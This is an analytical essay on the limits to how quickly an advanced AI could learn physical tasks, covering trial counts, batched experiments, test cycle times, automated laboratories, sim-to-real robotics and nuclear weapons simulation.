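Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues more cautiously from research on human expertise. People become experts through practice, but only if they find out when they are wrong. Weather forecasters get this feedback and become good at forecasting, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists get much poorer feedback and improve little with experience. Some people also learn more than others from the same practice. A few children learning an instrument make far fewer mistakes the second time they play a piece, apparently because they remember what went wrong the first time. Sotala infers that a machine with a larger working memory and closer attention to its errors could need less data than people, as well as less time. He expects the gains to run out eventually but sees no reason for this to happen at the human level,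 since energy use and the width of the birth canal limit human brains. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes a similar case about biology, but concedes that the slowness of the physical world could be the main limit on a young AI.

Sotala also doubts that the need to interact with the world would slow an AI much. Chess players spend more time predicting grandmasters' moves in published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could likewise test its predictions against recorded material. He thinks it could learn mathematics, software security and much about human behaviour this way, although physics would probably need new experiments. The argument is weakest for tacit knowledge, because records tend to leave it out.

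### Counting the bits in a trial

Yudkowsky's first limit implies a minimum number of trials. A trial with k distinguishable outcomes gives at most log₂(k) bits, so a yes-or-no trial gives at most one bit and a trial with eight possible outcomes gives at most three. Identifying one of N equally likely causes takes log₂(N) bits. The learner therefore needs at least log₂(N) divided by log₂(k) trials, rounded up.

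Suppose a machine with 1,000 parts won't run because one part is faulty. In each trial, the learner replaces some parts and sees whether the machine starts. Ten trials are enough if it replaces half of the parts that could still be faulty each time. Nine are too few, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 cases. A mechanic who replaced one part at a time would need about 500 trials on average. If each trial gave one of ten clearly distinct readings instead, three trials could be enough, because three such readings can distinguish 1,000 cases.

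Better reasoning cuts the number of trials the learner needs from 500 to ten without any new equipment. If each trial gives only a yes-or-no result, reasoning can't reduce the number further, but richer measurements can. A single thermal image contains millions of bits and might show the faulty part glowing, although most of those bits usually concern something else, such as the colour of the casing.

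Prior knowledge also reduces the number of trials, because it leaves fewer possibilities to distinguish. If service records narrow the fault to 30 parts, five yes-or-no trials are enough. Even an uncertain hint from one conversation could save more trials than a lot of extra thinking. If a retired mechanic names one part and is right nine times out of ten, the learner can test that part first and will need about two trials on average instead of ten.

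### Noise and rare failures

The calculation so far assumes that every result is correct. If a yes-or-no result is wrong with probability p, a trial gives at most 1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits. If one result in ten is wrong, this limit is about 0.53 bits, and the minimum for the 1,000-part machine rises from ten trials to about 19. If three in ten are wrong, the minimum rises to about 84. If half are wrong, no learner can get any information from the trials.

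Much of what looks like noise comes from causes that nobody is measuring. Suppose a plant's yield varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and a new setting raises the average by one point. For that improvement to equal two standard errors, the learner needs about 200 batches with the old setting and 200 with the new one. If it discovers that humidity causes much of the variation, and drying the air cuts the standard deviation to 2.5 points, it needs only about 50 with each. Reasoning can suggest that humidity is the cause, but somebody still has to install a sensor to measure it and a dryer to control it.

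Ruling out rare failures also takes a minimum number of trials. A learner needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident, from test runs alone, that a process fails less than once in 1,000 runs. It could manage with fewer if it understood the cause of failure well enough to trigger failures deliberately, for instance by running the process hotter than normal. A learner that could tolerate frequent failures could also skip most of these runs.

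### Engineers against algorithms

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) measured how many trials skilled people need on an industrial problem. The researchers, who work for the chip-equipment maker Lam Research, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop a plasma etch, a process that cuts a deep, narrow hole in a film on a silicon wafer. Players chose a recipe (settings such as pressure, power, gas flow and temperature) and received measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. The laboratory was simulated, because differences between real wafers and machines would have made the results hard to compare. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes another $1,000, which reflected real costs. Players aimed to hit the target at the lowest cost, and a random recipe had about a 1 in 33,000 chance of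 hitting it.

The best of six professional engineers reached the target for $105,000. If that engineer used the engineers' average of four recipes per batch, that was about 84 recipes. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next recipe. They began with 32 random recipes and no information about etching. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer, and one attempt that the researchers allowed to continue cost $739,000.

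The best approach combined an engineer with an algorithm. The best engineer began the work, narrowed the range of settings to search, and handed the results to the algorithm partway through. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median total cost was $52,000. The engineer could get close to the target quickly by knowing roughly what each setting did. But near the target the engineers struggled to get every measurement right at once, perhaps because they nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time, whereas the algorithms changed many. Handing over too early gave the algorithm too little guidance, and handing over too late meant paying for trials that the algorithm would have chosen better.

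If a random recipe has a 1 in 33,000 chance of working, finding one that works takes about 15 bits of information. Fifteen yes-or-no trials could in principle supply that, if each ruled out half the remaining possibilities. The engineer's narrower range raised the odds to about 1 in 370, which left about 8.5 bits to find. Each trial in the simulation also returned far more than a yes or no, so a better learner could need far fewer than the best engineer's 84 recipes. Nobody knows how many trials it could save, because a player cannot tell in advance which recipes a result will rule out. The simulation also removed much of the variation that makes real trials harder to interpret.

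These algorithms are now a poor guide to AI, since they lacked the background knowledge that a language model gets from reading. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, gave two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, a simpler task. In atomic layer deposition, two gases coat a surface in alternating doses, and each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface. The models had to find how long to supply each gas in a simulated reactor, with no information about the particular process. They used between about 5 and 26 trials on average, depending on the model, the process and the starting guess. These counts need to be judged alongside the quality of the results, because the models sometimes stopped too soon. On a slow process with a poor starting guess, GPT-5 reported success in all ten runs after 18 trials on average, but the coating grew at only 86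 per cent of its full rate. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) likewise reports that agents consistently used much less experimental time than they had.

*VPEvolve* (2026) describes a stricter test on a related problem in chipmaking. Light distorts the shapes it prints on a wafer, so engineers write recipes for correcting the mask that carries the pattern. A language-model agent wrote such recipes with only ten evaluations for each case, and its largest errors were smaller than those of all seven competing methods. The agent had process manuals and tools for analysing the layout, and it wrote down what it learned from each trial to use in the next. But commercial software evaluated the recipes, so the test does not show how the agent would cope with the variation of a real factory.

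The invented example at the start assumed a fourfold reduction, with a better learner needing 50 trials where a human team needed 200. In the etching contest, the combination cost about half as much as the best engineer, and senior engineers cost about half as much as junior ones, so the saving was roughly fourfold only compared with junior engineers. A better learner might save more on an equally well-measured process, but a fourfold reduction would be too optimistic for a process with very noisy results or rare failures.

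### Robots learning a new manual task

The number of demonstrations a robot needs varies greatly with the task. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Tony Zhao and colleagues taught a pair of cheap robot arms tasks such as slotting a battery into a device, with success rates of 80 to 90 per cent from ten minutes of demonstrations. In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), a Google DeepMind team recorded more than 26,000 demonstrations, or about 5,000 per task, for five harder tasks that included tying shoelaces and hanging up shirts.

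Robots now need fewer demonstrations because their models have already trained on other tasks. Google DeepMind said in June 2025 that its Gemini Robotics On-Device model could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations. *EgoScale*, a 2026 paper from Nvidia, reported adapting a system to a new task with a single robot demonstration. The earlier training can require a lot of data. The robotics company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had used 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years of continuous work. But a developer does this training only once, and each new task then needs much less data.

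Robots can also improve by practising. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jianlan Luo and colleagues trained robots on real equipment while a person stepped in to correct them. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded almost every time at tasks such as fitting components to a computer motherboard.

Gathering the data for one short task takes hours or days. A whole job is harder, because a mistake at any step can spoil it. A robot that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will do so 82 per cent of the time. Researchers could also set up the published tasks repeatedly on a bench, unlike a repair inside a running plant.

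### Why mathematics and code are a poor guide

AI's fast mastery of mathematics or programming does not mean it would learn a physical process as quickly, though people often assume so. *Limits to Learning* warns against extrapolating from Go in this way, because the program got virtually unlimited data by playing against itself. Mathematics and code have a similar advantage, since checking each attempt takes little time. If an agent finds a working program on its thousandth attempt and each check takes a second, it finishes in about 17 minutes, whereas a thousand attempts at a process that takes a day to test would take nearly three years.

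Nor does the agent's use of a thousand attempts show that it would need that many physical trials. An agent that can check its work at almost no cost has little reason to limit its attempts, so it may have made far more than it would need if each one were expensive. Skill at mathematics should also help it design better trials and learn more from their results. Tests that limit attempts, as *VPEvolve* did, are therefore more informative than tests that only record whether the AI eventually succeeds. A good test would use real equipment, count every failed trial, and give experienced engineers the same budget.

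## Which trials must wait for one another

A learner that needs a given number of trials will finish sooner if some of them can run at the same time. A round is a batch of trials that run at the same time and whose results the learner needs before it can choose the next batch. Cycle time is the time from starting a trial to having its result. With enough equipment, the total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the cycle time, however many trials each round contains.

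Suppose a learner needs 1,000 trials of three months each. The trials take 250 years if they run one after another, two years if they run in eight rounds of 125, and three months if they all run at once. Two forecasters can therefore agree about the trials and still differ a thousandfold about the delay, if one assumes strict sequence and the other assumes a single round.

Equipment can also limit the pace. With only 50 test rigs, the learner needs 20 rounds, or five years, even if eight rounds would have given it enough information. Fast thinking shortens only the pauses between rounds. If human planners needed two weeks between rounds, an AI that needed a minute would save about 14 weeks over eight rounds.

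### When a few rounds are enough

A learner with ten copies of the 1,000-part machine, all with the same faulty part, could run the ten yes-or-no trials at once, instead of using each trial to halve the number of suspects left by the one before. It would give every part a different ten-digit binary number. On the first machine it would replace all the parts whose number has a 1 in the first place, on the second all those with a 1 in the second place, and so on. A machine will start only if its faulty part was replaced, so writing a 1 for each machine that starts and a 0 for each that doesn't, in order, gives the faulty part's number.

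Other searches can finish in fewer rounds only by running more trials. Suppose a glue fails above some temperature, and the learner has to find which of 1,000 possible temperatures is the limit. With one oven it can halve the range each round and finish in ten rounds. With three ovens it can test the midpoint and both possible next temperatures at once, and finish in five. Reducing the rounds further takes many more ovens, with 31 needed to finish in two rounds and 999 to finish in one.

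Statisticians study a noisier version of this trade-off as the bandit problem. A doctor has two treatments and does not know which is better. Every patient who gets the worse one adds to a total loss called regret. If the doctor sees each patient's result before treating the next, the best achievable worst-case regret over T patients grows roughly as √T. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015) showed in *Batched bandit problems* that if the doctor must treat patients in M batches and sees results only at the end of each, this regret grows roughly as T raised to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)).

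The exponent falls quickly towards one half as batches are added. For a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a fully sequential trial gives a regret of about 1,000. Two batches give about 10,000, three about 2,700, four about 1,600 and five about 1,250. The doctor gives both treatments equally in the early batches, drops one as soon as it is clearly worse, and gives everyone in the last batch the treatment that looks better. Each batch has to be much larger than the one before. With three batches, the first would end after about 2,700 patients and the second after about 139,000.

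*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any fixed number of options. The number of batches needed to match the worst-case performance of running T trials one at a time grows only as log log T. A stricter standard, which requires much lower regret when one option is clearly the best, takes roughly log T batches, or about 14 for a million trials. Adjusting the batch sizes as results come in has almost no advantage over fixing them beforehand. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019) also found that a logarithmic number of batches is enough when the options share features, so that a trial of one gives information about others.

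These theorems assume that all the options are known from the start, that their average payoffs do not change, and that the noise is well behaved. They also count bad trials as losses, which makes sense for a doctor treating patients. But a learner that cared only about time could test every known option in a single large round. It could test fifty known glues this way, for example, but only after realizing that the joint needs glue.

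### When more trials per round do not help

In some problems each answer determines what the next question should be. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface that may have sharp creases. The surface depends on d settings, where d is large. In each round the searcher can pick many points and learn the height and slope at each. The number of points may grow as any fixed power of d, such as d² or d³.

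Ordinary gradient descent uses one point per round and steps downhill from it. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no parallel method does significantly better until the number of rounds reaches about √d, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million settings, testing extra points in each round would barely help for about the first 1,000 rounds. After that, parallel queries do save rounds, and the paper gives a method that uses them.

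The proof builds on a surface that the mathematician Arkadi Nemirovski devised in 1994. Its height at any point is the height of the highest of many tilted planes there, each sloping in a hidden direction and set slightly lower than the one before. When there are very many settings, a point chosen without knowledge of a hidden direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to it. The tilts of the undiscovered planes then barely affect their heights at that point, so the small steps between them decide which of them is highest. The searcher sees only the slope of the top plane, which is either the next undiscovered one or one it already knows. Testing a thousand points at once reveals one new direction, the same as testing a single point, so the searcher has to find the directions one after another and running trials in parallel doesn't speed up the search.

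Few factory processes resemble this worst-case surface. The directions a learner needs to find in a real process aren't picked at random, so knowing some chemistry would help it find them. Many processes also have only a few settings that matter. With five settings at ten levels each, 100,000 trials would cover every combination in one round. With 20 settings, the same approach would take 10²⁰ trials, so the learner would have to use earlier results to choose later trials.

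In physical equipment, though, one problem often hides another. Suppose a new pump has twelve faults, and each one stops the pump before the next can appear. A hundred copies of the pump will all stop at the first fault, so the learner needs twelve rounds of testing to find all twelve faults. If it can test four sections of the pump on separate rigs, with three faults in each, it needs three rounds, plus at least one more for the complete pump. The bomb programmes' workshop tests probably saved time in this way.

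Sometimes one trial has to produce the material for the next. Geneticists who want to move a gene from one strain of mouse into another traditionally cross the carriers with the new strain for about ten generations, because each cross removes about half of the old strain's remaining DNA. Each generation takes roughly ten weeks, so ten take about two years. But Markel and colleagues showed in 1997 that breeding more mice per generation could reduce the number of generations to about five, if breeders tested the offspring's DNA and bred only from those that had inherited the least from the old strain.

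### How long one round takes

The time each round takes varies even more than the number of rounds. Dario Amodei, who worked in biology before becoming chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimates roughly in *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing bacteria or other cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months or more, and experiments on people often take years. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that a chip wafer takes about 12 weeks on average to pass through a plant, and up to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

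Durability tests are slow because materials and parts take time to wear out. Under JESD47, a standard from the semiconductor body JEDEC, manufacturers run sample chips for 1,000 hours in an oven at 125°C. The lighting industry's usual test of LED lamps lasts at least 6,000 hours. Metal parts in engines may have to survive a billion loads, and a machine that applies 50 loads a second takes 231 days to apply that many.

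| Trial | Time to one result | Eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | Days to weeks | Weeks to months |
| Chip in a hot oven | 42 days | 11 months |
| Mouse generation | 10 weeks | 18 months |
| Wafer through a chip plant | 12 weeks | 22 months |
| A billion loads at 50 a second | 231 days | 5 years |
| LED lamp | 250 days | 5½ years |

A learner would not always have to wait this long. Wafers spend much of their 12 weeks queueing for machines, so a plant can rush an important batch through. Engineers working on one step can also run test wafers through only that step and its neighbours. The full 12 weeks matter when they need to know whether the finished chip works.

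### Speeding up a slow test

Many kinds of ageing are chemical reactions, and heat speeds them up. The Arrhenius equation gives the speed-up factor as exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]. T₁ is the normal temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier molecules must overcome to react, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

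If a failure has an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a component that normally runs at 55°C (328 K) ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C (398 K). A 47-day test at the higher temperature is then equivalent to ten years of normal use, and JEDEC's 1,000 hours would be equivalent to almost nine years. A learner that needed the component to last only one year could test whether it does in under five days.

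The factor is very sensitive to the activation energy. If the true value were 0.5 electronvolts, the component would age only 22 times as fast, and the 47-day test would cover less than three years. At 1.0 electronvolts, the factor would be about 500. The learner can estimate the activation energy by testing samples at several high temperatures at once, which takes more ovens but no extra rounds.

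It still has to assume that the component fails in the same way when hot as it does in normal use. A plastic seal may melt at a temperature it would never meet in service, and a test in a hot, dry oven will miss corrosion that damp would cause in the contacts. Some damage to transistors gets worse in the cold. The easiest safeguard is to open up the failed samples and compare them with parts that failed in ordinary use, but a new product may not have any such parts yet.

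Engineers have other ways to shorten a test. In *Gigacycle Fatigue in Mechanical Practice* (2004), Claude Bathias and Paul Paris describe machines that vibrate a metal sample about 20,000 times a second, delivering a billion loads in 14 hours instead of 231 days. However, the metal can overheat, and corrosion has less time to act. LED makers estimate how long their lamps will last by measuring how fast the light fades and extending the curve, though the industry's method generally limits the projection to six times the length of the test. A learner that understood the material better might justify a longer projection, but it would still have to wait to find out whether it was right.

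### Automated laboratories

The best recent evidence on rounds comes from an experiment in which OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The model had to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein using machinery extracted from broken-up cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of salts, sugars, buffers and other ingredients. Robots prepared and incubated them in small wells, and the model used the results to design the next round.

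According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a GPT-5-driven lab tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The best one made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in the technical account, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, that the amount of protein per litre also rose by 27 per cent.

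The work took six months, although a reaction normally ran for only 20 hours. Six reactions in a row would have taken five days, or less than 3 per cent of the time. Each round covered between about 1,700 and 7,800 mixtures, which the robots worked through plate by plate, and reactions sometimes stayed in the incubator longer when the laboratory was busy. The company's staff also had to solve practical problems. In the first round, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40 per cent on some plates. Staff diluted some ingredients so that the dispenser could handle them accurately, and changed others that were forming solids. The typical variation then fell to 17 per cent. The laboratory needed this kind of know-how, among other things, before the model could learn much from the rounds.

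The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Some of the speed-up probably came from fixing these problems. A faster learner with more robots could shorten the rounds much further before the 20 hours became the limit.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the model. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, but by then staff had changed the DNA, improved the cell extract, and given GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Nobody ran the same search with more rounds and fewer trials in each, so the experiment cannot show whether six rounds was a good number. The result may also not carry over well to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best recipes on twelve others, only six appeared in amounts visible on a standard laboratory gel.

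Better guesses can reduce the number of trials without reducing the number of rounds of testing. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company's models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the designs worked, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical project. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory with a 12 per cent success rate has to test 24 of them for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, while one with a 28 per cent rate has to test ten. Either number could be tested in one round, so the better designer would save material but little time. Accuracy saves rounds when the first design has to work before the next stage can begin, or when the laboratory can run only a few tests at once.

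Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows how much the parallel and sequential parts of a project can differ. In September 2026 about 950 copies of its Claude model searched DNA databases for 21 hours. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the result. The search covered relatives of one family of enzymes, which copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. It found a group that sits beside a long series of repeated DNA units, a pattern that resembles the bacterial system behind CRISPR gene editing.

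950 copies could divide up the databases because none had to wait for another to finish reading. But finding out what the enzyme does requires experiments in which each result suggests the next. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) appeared on 23 September, and the version updated on 28 October still described the function as unknown. Those five weeks were already 40 times as long as the search, though they are a short time in biology and don't measure how long the answer would take if many laboratories worked on it.

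The 21 hours may also leave out some of the work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched theirs. Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' conversations and its biology team cannot read them. If the Copenhagen work did guide the search, finding the enzymes from scratch took much longer than a day.

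### Diminishing returns to intelligence

In his essay, Amodei argues that people should ask how much extra intelligence adds when something else is scarce, just as economists ask how much an extra worker adds when a factory is short of machines. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Like Kelly, he thinks they would still have to wait for slow experiments, and he adds that many experiments have to be done one after another. A large project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten.

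He estimates that such an AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. That is about ten times the normal pace, even though the AI workforce could do thousands of times as much thinking as today's biologists. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, because too many things would have to work the first time. He presents these figures as guesses, and they concern new science rather than skills people already have.

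Amodei also raises the main objection to his own argument, which is that a clever learner does not have to accept the experiments that people use now. It might replace an animal experiment with one on cells, or invent an instrument that does a month's work in an afternoon. Obstacles would hold it up at first, but it would find more and more ways around them. Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives most of the progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries do not depend on one another. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. If that delay came mostly from overlooking the possibility, rather than from waiting for experiments, past timetables overstate how long a better thinker would need.

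CRISPR is a favourable example because it was chosen with hindsight. For every overlooked idea that worked, dozens that looked just as good may have failed, and a learner in 1990 would have had to test those too. Faster methods also have to be validated, usually by comparing them with the slow ones. Suppose a learner wants to replace a three-month animal test with a two-day cell test. It first has to run both tests on a range of known substances, which it can do all at once in three months. Eight rounds of cell tests then take 16 days. If it also tests the winner on animals at the end, the whole project takes about six and a half months, compared with two years for eight rounds of animal tests.

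## How far simulation can replace physical trials

A learner that had to wait 12 weeks for each wafer or three months for each animal test would want to run as many trials as possible on a computer instead. A simulated trial can take less than a second, thousands can run at once, and failures break nothing. But only physical trials can show whether the simulation is right, so the time saved depends on how many of them it takes to build, check and correct it.

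### Moving a skill from a model to a machine

Robotics engineers have a lot of experience using simulation in place of physical trials. They start by modelling the robot and its surroundings, including the weight of each part, the strength of the motors and the friction between surfaces. A program then practises in the model, usually by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and shifts towards those that score higher.

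A program that practised in only one model would learn to exploit that model's mistakes. If the simulated floor had too much grip, a walking robot might learn a stride that slips on a real floor. Engineers therefore vary the physical parameters at random between practice runs, a technique called domain randomization. The floor may be slippery in one run and rough in the next, and the motors may respond a little late or the robot may carry extra weight. A skill that works in all these conditions will probably work on the real floor too, as long as the real friction lies within the simulated range.

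The engineers then test the skill on hardware, where it usually does worse. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap. If the skill scores J₁ in simulation and J₂ on the real machine, the gap is |J₁ − J₂|. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish this loss from the physical inaccuracies that cause it. No simulator matches reality exactly, but they point out that none needs to, because a skill can tolerate some errors in the model.

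Finally, the engineers use the hardware results to correct the simulation and train again. In *ASAP* (2025), Tairan He and colleagues recorded a humanoid robot's real movements and trained a second program to correct the simulation until the simulated movements matched the recordings. They then continued training the skill in the corrected simulation.

These corrections require physical trials, so simulation reduces the waiting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a learner practising only on the machine would need 50 trials, one a day. With simulation, it spends five days measuring the machine well enough to model it, then two days testing each version of the skill. If it succeeds after three corrections, it has tested four versions, and the work takes 13 days instead of 50. But the corrections could take much longer if the model leaves out something important, such as the way parts expand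 as they warm up.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

The best-known early success was a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at OpenAI trained it entirely in simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the hand only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube. It practised for about 13,000 simulated years, which took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines. The team kept changing the simulation and the program during training, so a second attempt might have needed less practice.

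Training began with a simulation based on measurements of the real hand, and the computer automatically widened the range of each physical parameter whenever the program performed well. By the end, the simulated cube weighed from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60 to 140 per cent of its real strength.

The researchers then ran ten trials on the real hand with each way of sensing the cube. The table gives the results for the best program.

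| How the hand sensed the cube's faces | Completed 15 face turns | Completed 26 face turns |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

Almost any scrambled cube needs fewer than 26 turns, so the harder test was close to the worst case. A program trained with ranges that people had chosen never completed even 15 turns.

Akkaya and colleagues measured the gap more precisely on an easier task, in which the hand had to turn a plain block to as many as 50 target positions in a row. The best program averaged 46.7 positions in simulation and 32.0 on the real hand. The program with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. The simulated scores alone would have made the two programs look about equally good.

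Small changes to the equipment also mattered. An older program averaged 18.8 targets when the team first tested it, but 4.0 when they tested it again after modifying the hand and its surroundings. A learner trained in simulation for one machine could have similar trouble after a repair.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Simulation works best for walking and flying. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025), Younggyo Seo and colleagues trained walking skills in simulation in 15 minutes on a single graphics card, then used them on real humanoid robots. In *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025), Hyeongjun Kim and colleagues reported that their four-legged robot could jump a 1.3-metre gap and run across stepping stones at 4 metres a second. In April 2025, a Delft University of Technology drone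 with a control program also trained in simulation beat three former world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, reaching 95.8 kilometres an hour.

These machines touch their surroundings in few places or not at all, and they can often correct a small error with the next step or turn of a propeller. A hand touches an object in many places at once and may drop it after one slip. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that contact is hard to simulate because real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can stick, slip or separate. Simulators simplify contact to run quickly, for example by treating it as a single point. Most also assume that objects are rigid, which is wrong for cloth or rubber, and leave out wear and heat.

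Robots can now learn simple grasping without any practice on real hardware. In *DexFormer 2.0* (2026), a skill trained in simulation succeeded in 23 of 25 real attempts to grasp an object and put it in a basket. It succeeded in 17 of 25 with a type of hand that the main training had not included. A fixed script took over once the object was close to its target position, so the learned skill covered only the first part of the job. *DexLatentWorld* (2026) replaced the usual physics equations with a model trained on data to predict how a scene would change. A robot with an unfamiliar hand used it to complete 43 of 50 pushes and grasps, including eight of ten attempts to pick up a scarf. This approach can therefore work with soft materials, at least for a simple grasp.

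Turning an object within the hand is still much harder. The best program in *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) averaged only two cube turns in a row on a real hand, although the researchers had carefully measured the hardware and randomized the simulated physics. Real data helps. *DEXTERA* (2026) reports that training on simulated and real data together raised average success on real robots from 29.2 to 61.9 per cent. The researchers tested only short tasks and have yet to show that the method works on long ones.

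A superhuman learner could probably write better models of contact than today's engineers. It would still have to measure how a particular rubber grips or how quickly a particular blade wears, unless somebody had already published the numbers. At present, it could probably learn to move around a factory almost entirely in simulation, but it would need many more real trials to learn to fit a soft seal.

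### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular machine or plant, updated with measurements from it. Sensors record quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow, vibration and power use. The twin predicts each sensor's reading, and a program adjusts the twin when the actual readings differ from the predictions.

Suppose the twin of a chemical plant predicts that cooling water will leave a heat exchanger at 40°C, but the thermometer reads 37°C. If the flow and the incoming temperatures are as expected, the program may adjust the model to show that deposits are slowing the transfer of heat. The operators can then use the twin to decide when to clean the pipes. But a faulty thermometer could give the same reading, and then the adjustment would make the model wrong. A twin would also miss anything the sensors don't measure, such as the new smells that experienced operators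 noticed on their walks at the chemical company Shaw visited.

One such model increased the energy produced by a wind farm in India. Each turbine slows the air behind it, which reduces the power of the turbines downwind. Operators normally point every turbine straight into the wind. Turning the front ones slightly aside reduces their own power but steers the slow air away from the others. In *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model increases utility-scale energy production* (2022), Michael Howland and colleagues built a model of the air flow, fitted it to data from the farm, and used it to choose the angles. The farm produced 1.2 per cent more energy overall (±0.4 percentage points) and 3.0 per cent more (±0.7 percentage points) at the wind speeds the method was meant for.

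Before relying on the model, Howland and colleagues spent months testing its predictions on the real turbines, including at many angles they expected to be worse than the best ones. They needed several more months to measure the gain. A faster computer would not have shortened either experiment, because they had to wait for enough wind from the right directions.

A digital twin also needs measurements from a working plant. It could help a learner improve a factory or train for rare breakdowns without causing them. It would help much less with starting up the first plant of a new kind, because there are no measurements yet to update it.

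### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

Nuclear weapons design has been the longest test of how far simulation can replace physical trials. American designers have had some of the world's fastest computers for decades, and their programs are based on well-established physics. They also had a strong reason to rely on simulation, because a full test could take years to prepare.

The nuclear weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said they could not predict a weapon's performance from physics alone. Their computer codes all involved approximations, so they adjusted the codes to agree with test results and did not use a new one until it reproduced earlier tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released was within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and they did not know why. One designer warned that several models could match the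 same test and still be completely wrong in other circumstances.

The United States has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since September 1992, but it has kept its weapons in service. In October 2026 the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) described President Trump's threat to resume testing. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002), an anthropologist's study of Los Alamos, explains that the laboratories replaced the tests with a combination of simulation, records of past explosions, inspections of ageing weapons, and small experiments that produce no nuclear explosion. Designers became "assessors", who judge whether a defect in an existing weapon matters. One senior designer asked who would certify the next generation of experts, now that nobody could prove themselves in a test.

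Nuclear weapons are among the most demanding technologies ever built, yet the United States has not carried out a full test of one for more than thirty years. Pessimists can cite this as evidence that simulation can replace physical trials. Optimists can reply that American laboratories had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, over half of the nuclear explosions the Arms Control Association counts worldwide. A learner would not have the records of those tests unless it stole them.

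Optimists can also point to how cautious the laboratories still are. In 1993 the fastest computer at Los Alamos could do about 60 billion calculations a second. El Capitan, which Livermore brought into use in 2024, can do about 1.7 quintillion, almost 30 million times as many. Yet the laboratories have stayed close to designs they have already tested. The Department of Energy (2023) says that the key nuclear components of the W93, a new submarine warhead, will come from deployed or previously tested designs, so the weapon will need no further nuclear test. Los Alamos expects the W93 to enter service in the mid-2030s. The laboratories' physical experiments also continue. In September 2026 the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for the weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to check the models it uses to detect other countries' tests.

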